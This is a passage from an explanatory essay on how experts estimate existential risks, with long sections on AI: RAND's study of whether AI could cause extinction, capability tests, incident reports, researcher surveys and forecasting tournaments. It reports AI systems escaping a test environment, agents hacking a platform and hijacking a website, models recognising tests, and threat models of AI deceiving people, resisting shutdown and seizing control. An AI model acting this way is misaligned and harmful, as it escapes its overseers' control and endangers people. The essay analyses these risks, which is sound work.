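Wagner and Weitzman were much less worried about hazards with no precedent. They wrote that robots had never taken over the world and that, if forced to give a probability, they would make it "very, very small". They quoted upper limits of between 0.0000002% and 0.002% for the probability of a strangelet disaster, and said this might as well be zero. With 7 billion people alive at the time, the higher limit allowed for up to 140,000 expected deaths. Kent had found the same problem in the collider safety reports.

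They also treated poor knowledge of the extremes as a reason to worry more about climate change, but the absence of any past case as a reason to worry less about robots. They could defend this by saying that scientists understand how carbon dioxide causes warming, whereas nobody had a comparable theory of how robots would take over. That is a good reason to trust the climate estimate more, but it does not show that the probability of a robot takeover is tiny.

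Wagner and Weitzman admitted they were not experts on the other hazards. Their comparison is a better argument for spending more on climate change than for ranking it first, because they had a model of warming but only brief impressions of most of the other hazards.

The table below separates the evidence that people have counted from the parts they have modelled or had to judge.

| Hazard | Counted | Modelled | Judged |
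|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Craters and known asteroids | Undiscovered asteroids, orbits, impact energy and local damage | The size needed for a global catastrophe, and whether anyone would survive |
| Nuclear war | Attacks in 1945, known crises and false alarms | Blast damage, soot and lost harvests, with large disagreements about soot | Leaders' decisions, escalation, and whether survivors could recover |
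| Climate change | Emissions, temperatures and evidence of past climates | Warming on each path of emissions, with extreme warming poorly understood | Future policy, deaths from extreme warming, and the risk of wider collapse |

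## AI risk: what stands in for a record

For the other hazards, people can count at least some of the steps that lead to disaster. For AI, they have to rely on arguments about how a catastrophe could happen, tests of AI systems, incidents that might be early warnings, and the opinions of researchers.

### How a catastrophe could happen

Scribner (2026) writes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that experts mostly worry about two routes to catastrophe. People might use powerful AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, or they might lose control of an AI system that hides what it is doing and resists being shut down.

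The second worry often involves recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first machine to far surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people needed to make. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, objects that today's systems improve only particular parts of themselves, under human direction. The essay compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made progress on components of a cell but can't get them to sustain one another.

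That is a reason to doubt that runaway improvement is inevitable, but it is little help in estimating how likely it is. Work on synthetic life has been slow, while AI has advanced very quickly. Klainerman's own essay mentions OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. AI might also do enormous harm without improving itself, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

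### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change.

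The nuclear war scenario did not disprove it, because the team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads.

The RAND team found pathogens harder to dismiss, though a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, far more than the 5,000-person threshold for extinction in the 2022 tournament. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. In its report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

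The clearest threat came from greenhouse gases. The team thought people could survive ordinary climate change, even if they had to move to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a potential falsification of its hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would help bring this about.

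Vermeer's team concluded that AI would fail unless it had four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without them. Suppose Tom gives each of these a 20% chance, assuming AI already has the ones before it, and Priya gives each an 80% chance:

Tom: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%  
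Priya: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

Their answers differ by a factor of 256, although neither is certain about any step. RAND's study doesn't settle whose answer is closer to the truth, because the team asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

The study has other gaps. A very capable AI might use a method the team did not consider. The team also left out the possibility that an AI takes permanent control of the world without immediately killing everyone. That would already be an existential catastrophe, and the AI would have no deadline for whatever it did next.

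Some precautions make sense even without knowing the probability of an AI catastrophe. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics, which would help whether or not AI caused the catastrophe. Vermeer also argues against halting AI development, because people would give up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That conclusion depends on the probability, which the study did not estimate.

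### What tests can and can't rule out

Researchers can test whether AI systems have the abilities that a catastrophe would require, such as planning over long periods or evading oversight. Scribner reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

A system that passes such a test has that ability, at least in those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret because better tools or instructions might have changed the result. The system may also have behaved differently because it recognised the test. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models now recognise when people are testing them.

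Even a perfect test would apply only to the systems that exist today. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers the current risk low but thinks AI could kill everyone within ten years (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Those views are compatible because the second is about systems not yet built.

A test of what an AI system can do also doesn't measure how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Many people know how to derail a train, but deliberate derailments are rare because few people want to cause one and railways take precautions. To turn a test result into a probability of catastrophe, someone would have to estimate how often AI systems would attempt something dangerous and how often the safeguards would fail.

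### Incidents and near misses

Incidents provide some evidence about both. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment by July 2026. Scribner links to reports of two recent examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously: a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI agents.

These incidents resemble nuclear false alarms in that something went wrong without leading to mass deaths. Analysts of nuclear war at least know what would have to happen next: officers would have to believe the alarm, and a leader would have to order a launch. Nobody has an agreed list of steps between a hacked website and a global catastrophe. The basic sum is:

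catastrophes per year = incidents per year × chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe

Suppose there are 20 serious incidents a year. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the risk is about 2% a year. If the chance is one in 10 million, it is 0.0002%. Counting the incidents more carefully would do little to narrow that 10,000-fold range. Estimates of accidental nuclear war have the same weakness, but estimates of AI risk have further problems.

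One difficulty is deciding what to count. An escape by two models could count as one incident or two, and a later attack by them on an outside organisation might count as another. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that includes an entry for Coxon's resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). A resignation may be a useful warning, but it should not be counted together with break-ins.

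Calculating a rate also requires a measure of how much people use AI. If incidents rose from 10 in a million runs to 40 in 10 million, the count would have quadrupled while the rate per run fell by 60%. Better monitoring could also raise the count even if the systems behaved the same way. And companies replace their models so often that last year's rate may not apply to this year's systems.

The incidents should still change the mind of anyone who thought AI agents would never break out of a test and attack another organisation. They should matter less to someone who expected such behaviour but believes today's systems are far from being able to cause a catastrophe.

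### Surveys of AI researchers

With no rate to calculate, people often turn to surveys. In 2023, for the best-known one, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. One version of the main question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

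Other versions of the question had medians of 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These figures can't be compared directly with RAND's findings, because the question also covered disasters that people would survive.

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have bothered to answer. The response rate was only about 15%. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others. If half of the respondents gave 5% or more, only a third of all the researchers contacted would hold that view, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%.

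AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the organisation behind it, gives good reasons to doubt that worried researchers inflated the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%.

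That last result makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 5% median. But it also suggests that many respondents had not analyzed the question in detail. Someone who has barely considered it may choose 5% simply to mean "unlikely, but possible".

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the FAQ in October 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody added new safeguards.

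That sounds much more alarming than the 2023 survey, but "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. The forecasting studies' threshold for a global catastrophe is 800 times as many deaths, and an expensive cyberattack could meet the financial criterion without killing anyone. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more, but the categories overlap, so adding the probabilities would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

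Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot about this question, so their answers probably reflect human opinion more than they provide independent evidence.

### Tools or agents?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the beliefs behind people's "P(doom)", slang for their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Field had 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited, rate their agreement with nine statements about AI, but did not ask them for a P(doom).

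The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a tool that people could control. They tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved system, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Respondents in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed that people could always turn AI off, and 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge.

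Field found that many experts knew little about safety research. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

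The evidence for that explanation is fairly weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their views hardly changed, whichever passage it was. A few minutes of reading is a poor test of whether the arguments persuade people, but the result doesn't support the theory that sceptics simply haven't heard them.

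The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Still, the split between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent probably explains some of the disagreement. Someone who is sure that people can always switch AI off has little reason to fear losing control of it, however capable it becomes.

Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A person could agree with that while putting the risk at 1% or at 50%, so respondents who share this concern may still disagree widely about the odds.

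### What laboratory staff said in September 2026

When Coxon resigned, he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly supported him, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside those of other prominent figures, and Scribner collected some more:

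| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10% to 20% | Human extinction |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", which people define differently |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" |

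Each of these estimates is one person's opinion. Only Hubinger's has a deadline, and Amodei's could include disasters that most people would survive, so an average of them would have no clear meaning. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better methods of alignment, meaning ways to make AI do what people want. His forecast is conditional, so it gives no overall probability unless someone also estimates how likely people are to build superintelligence without those methods.

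Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Axios similarly notes that AI researchers may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside the field are more likely to interpret that number like an estimate from an aircraft engineer, who can draw on tests and accident records.

### Who studies the risk and who benefits

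Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that experts' estimates are too high because of who chooses to study AI risk. A survey of safety researchers could therefore overstate the concern among everyone with relevant knowledge. But a survey of people who build AI could understate that concern, since someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone might refuse to help build it.

Selection effects can be very strong in surveys of people who chose to attend an event. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, the median risk estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference, which may have raised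 their estimates.

After the talk, the median rose to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

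Money and reputation could also push estimates in either direction. A high number can attract donations to safety research or sell books. Some people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that might value it at $2 trillion, and saying its product could end the world makes the product sound powerful. That explanation seems doubtful, because the same warning could put off investors and invite regulation. A low number can help companies avoid regulation and researchers avoid thinking of their work as dangerous.

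Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it does not make his forecast more accurate. In general, a person's interests are a reason to give their estimate less weight, but they are not evidence that the opposite is true.

One argument for taking the high estimates seriously is that they don't come only from campaigners. Researchers with little previous interest in the subject gave a median estimate of 5%, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Another is that abilities that once existed only in thought experiments, such as escaping from a test, have begun to appear in practice. If these people are right, it would be too late to act by the time there was a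 record of catastrophes.

Sceptics can reply that a thousand people who have read the same arguments don't provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence. None of them has had feedback on forecasts of this kind, and a median of 5% might be the sort of number people give when they are unsure. The surveys are still strong evidence against the once common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it, and AI Impacts gives this as a main reason for running them. They are much weaker evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 0.5% or 20%, and AI Impacts says people should treat the answers as rough estimates and investigate the danger further before acting on the exact numbers.

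## Forecasting tournaments: where superforecasters and experts part

Many of the researchers who answered the AI surveys had barely considered the question before. Forecasting tournaments require much more work. Participants write down their reasons, argue with people who disagree, and can earn money for doing both well. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the same people also forecast several hazards, so the results show how one group ranks them.

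### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how engaged and accurate people were. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

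*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's results, describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. In the last stage, participants could revise their forecasts once more.

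The experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suggested that experts who volunteer to debate extinction risks with strangers are probably more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues.

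Some of the specialist groups were also very small. Only 13 nuclear experts forecast the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 14 specialists in biological risk, eight of them graduate students, answered a survey before the tournament, and only seven answered the one after it.

### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives each group's median forecast. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures from Williams.

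| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at 0.0043%, far below their figures for AI and nuclear war.

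The AI experts supplied the AI figures, the nuclear experts the nuclear figures, and so on, so the expert columns can't be read as one group's ranking of the hazards. When Williams compared the answers that each group gave for all three hazards, every group put biological risk below both AI and nuclear war, even though the columns make engineered pathogens look more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The pathogen figures also come from the before-and-after surveys. The organisers kept the pathogen questions out of the main tournament because discussing in detail how a disease might kill everyone could help someone cause such an outbreak.

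The institute reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by about 10 points for AI and 4 for nuclear weapons. The experts' estimate is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for AI and twice as high for nuclear weapons.

Which extinction risk divides experts and superforecasters most depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war, so those two ratios are nearly the same. For engineered pathogens it is 100 times, though that ratio is based on only seven experts. In percentage points, the gap is again much larger for AI than for the other risks, and the difference in expected loss depends on the gap in points. With eight billion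 people alive, the 2.6-point gap on AI amounts to about 210 million expected deaths, and the half-point gap on nuclear war to about 38 million.

Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought it was that a catastrophe would leave almost nobody alive:

Nuclear, superforecasters: 0.074 ÷ 4 ≈ 2%  
Nuclear, experts: 0.55 ÷ 8 ≈ 7%  
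AI, superforecasters: 0.38 ÷ 2.13 ≈ 18%  
AI, experts: 3 ÷ 12 = 25%

These ratios of medians are only approximate, but they suggest that the groups disagreed about different things for AI and nuclear war. On AI, they differed mostly about whether there would be a catastrophe, whereas on nuclear war they differed more about whether anyone would survive one. The institute suggests that the nuclear disagreement was more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a conflict. The groups' forecasts that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030 were almost the same, at 4% and 4.5%, though only four nuclear experts answered that question.

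The superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear war also depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, they put nuclear war at 0.001% and AI at 0.0001%. For extinction by 2050, they put AI higher, at 0.03% against 0.01% for nuclear war, and by 2100 they considered AI five times as likely as nuclear war to be the cause.

People who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to do the same for nuclear war and disease. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested that this might come from a general belief about how fragile the world is. If so, part of the gap between the groups comes from that belief rather than from views about particular hazards, and the order of the hazards may be more trustworthy than the numbers. For example, if Ruth gives ten times Sam's estimate for every hazard because she thinks civilisation breaks easily, they still rank the hazards identically.

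### What the teams argued about

Each team wrote a summary of its arguments. According to Hadshar, the forecasters less worried about AI stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching them. The more worried forecasters replied that AI might attack people to avoid being shut down, could use weapons nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

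Superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed about how soon very capable AI would arrive, but this explains little of the gap between their extinction forecasts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high under this assumption. When the question extended to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, and the ratio fell to just over two, mainly because the superforecasters' median rose.

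Many arguments about nuclear war concerned the base rate. Forecasters most often put it at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Some then used the "rule of three", by which something that has not happened in n years probably has an annual chance below 3 ÷ n. For 77 years, that gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year. The superforecasters' median of 4% by 2100 is only about 0.05% a year, so the record is evidence against much higher figures but gives little support to this one.

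Natural diseases have a longer record, but forecasters still gave estimates far below the historical rate. Most teams put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.6% and the experts' was 8.1%. Both groups thought that vaccines, antibiotics and better public health had made the past a poor guide. That seems reasonable, but it means the superforecasters used judgement to cut the historical estimate to about a sixth, even though there were past cases to count.

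The forecasts for engineered pathogens are hard to reconcile. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was a hundred times the superforecasters', yet the experts expected fewer biological attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people. Their median forecast was zero such attacks by 2050, while the superforecasters' was about 0.19. Williams suggests that one or both groups had not connected their overall estimates to the ways a disaster might happen. The experts might also have been considering scenarios the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

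### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally pay people after the outcome is known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that this works badly for existential risk because feedback comes slowly. For forecasts about dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

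Suppose Lena thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but predicts that the median estimate will be 0.5% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Omar thinks the chance is 0.1% and predicts that both medians will be 0.1% too. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so Lena would score much better, even though her own estimate is higher than both. Researchers score people this way in the hope that those who understand the evidence well can also predict what other careful people will conclude from it.

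Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of every risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. The gap between these top scorers was less than threefold, compared with eightfold between the full groups.

I would not put much weight on this. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply know each other's habits. Reciprocal scores have some connection with accuracy on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for questions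 about 2100.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants disagreed nearly as much at the end about questions such as extinction from AI as they had at the beginning, according to Morris, in a post written with the institute. The organisers had expected the argument to bring them closer together. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, explains that the experts were meant to bring knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, so that together they would settle on good estimates.

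Several participants blamed the format in comments on the institute's announcement. One, whose dozen or so teammates mostly used anonymous usernames, had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. Replies often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another doubted that comment threads could change anyone's mind on such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether putting people in teams of superforecasters and experts had encouraged them to defend their own side.

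Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. People who followed the rules of probability and shared all their evidence should have moved closer together. Their failure to do so makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when the questions would not be resolved soon enough to prove them wrong. In support of this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

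Wishful or fearful thinking could produce that pattern, but someone who sincerely believes AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to help predict. If both groups expect the same outcome by 2030, that outcome will not show which group is right about 2100.

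### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute checked the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
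| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these results a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. The forecasts date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but forecasters are supposed to allow for surprises.

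The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts seem to have been too optimistic about the technologies they studied, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

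Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, though, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the first rule but not the second. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. They are no use for ranking catastrophes, because always predicting no change means giving extinction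 a 0% chance every year, which would be correct until extinction happened.

The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried about long-run risk than the rest. This is a fairly weak test, because there were only 38 questions and several measured the same thing, progress in AI. So nobody can yet use the accuracy scores to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI and the experts' 3%. For comparison, Hadshar lists an estimate of 1.9% from the forecasting site Metaculus.

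The errors about AI should still raise the superforecasters' estimate somewhat. They estimated that the risk by 2100 would be more than four times as high if AI could replace human labour by 2070, and progress since 2022 has made such AI by that date more likely. Even so, their higher estimate of 1% is only half of what the AI experts in the same follow-up survey gave without any assumption about timing.

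### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other effective altruists suggested the experts.

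Participants had eight weeks, background reading and video calls, which addressed some of the complaints about the tournament. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the arguments were not the reason. Karger sees no evidence that the two groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours, though they might have.

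The project also asked what would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would shift someone's view, and participants looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Their beliefs have to be consistent, so we can work out how far the estimate should fall if it does not happen:

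0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × x)  
x ≈ 0.09%

The sceptics would therefore change their minds a great deal in a case they considered very unlikely, and hardly at all otherwise. Resolving even one of the strongest cruxes would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The escapes and break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are relevant, but an AI that copied itself and resisted shutdown would be going further than one that left a test environment.

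Mostly different questions would change the two sides' minds, so settling one side's doubts would often not sway the other. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research and whether major powers would go to war, perhaps because a war would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics wanted evidence of new lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

These differences came from the groups' starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same problem of choosing past cases, and neither comparison is obviously right.

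The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought this was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against this one. That failure would be more convincing evidence if superforecasters had a better record on AI.

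### A disagreement about when

Despite the gap between their headline figures, the two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a huge fall in population and very low human wellbeing.

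The worried group and the sceptics differed most about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The thousand-year question changed both the period and the outcome, so it does not prove that timing explains everything. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. They must think that most of the danger comes later, that most of the bad outcomes would fall short of an existential catastrophe, or both.

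Priorities depend heavily on when AI might become dangerous. If the danger is centuries away, later generations will know more about AI and can do much of the work, so it makes sense to spend more on preventing nuclear war now. If it could arrive by 2045, waiting is much riskier. But the sceptics were not confident that people would keep AI under control in the end, and many considered their own estimates worryingly high.

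### Newer forecasts from a larger panel

The 2022 tournament's experts were few and unusual, and its forecasts are now old. The institute's newer project addresses both problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 AI experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. The panel's surveys also go to superforecasters and members of the public. Narayanan, who objects to basing policy on extinction probabilities, co-wrote the paper.

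*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked about catastrophe, defined as in 2022, and experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

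| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, these experts gave a slightly lower figure for 2100 than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. Assuming slow progress, their figure was close to the superforecasters' 2022 figure of 2.13%. It is more likely that the 2022 tournament attracted unusually worried experts than that experts in general have become less worried, because AI has advanced quickly since then. Some of the gap between experts and superforecasters therefore probably came from who took part.

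The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid AI progress, their median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. AI's place in the ranking therefore depends heavily on how fast it improves.

How people rank AI risk also depends on what they count as an AI catastrophe. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to disaster, so that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen, one person may count the deaths under AI and another under biological weapons. The first person will rank AI higher even if the two agree exactly about what is likely to happen.

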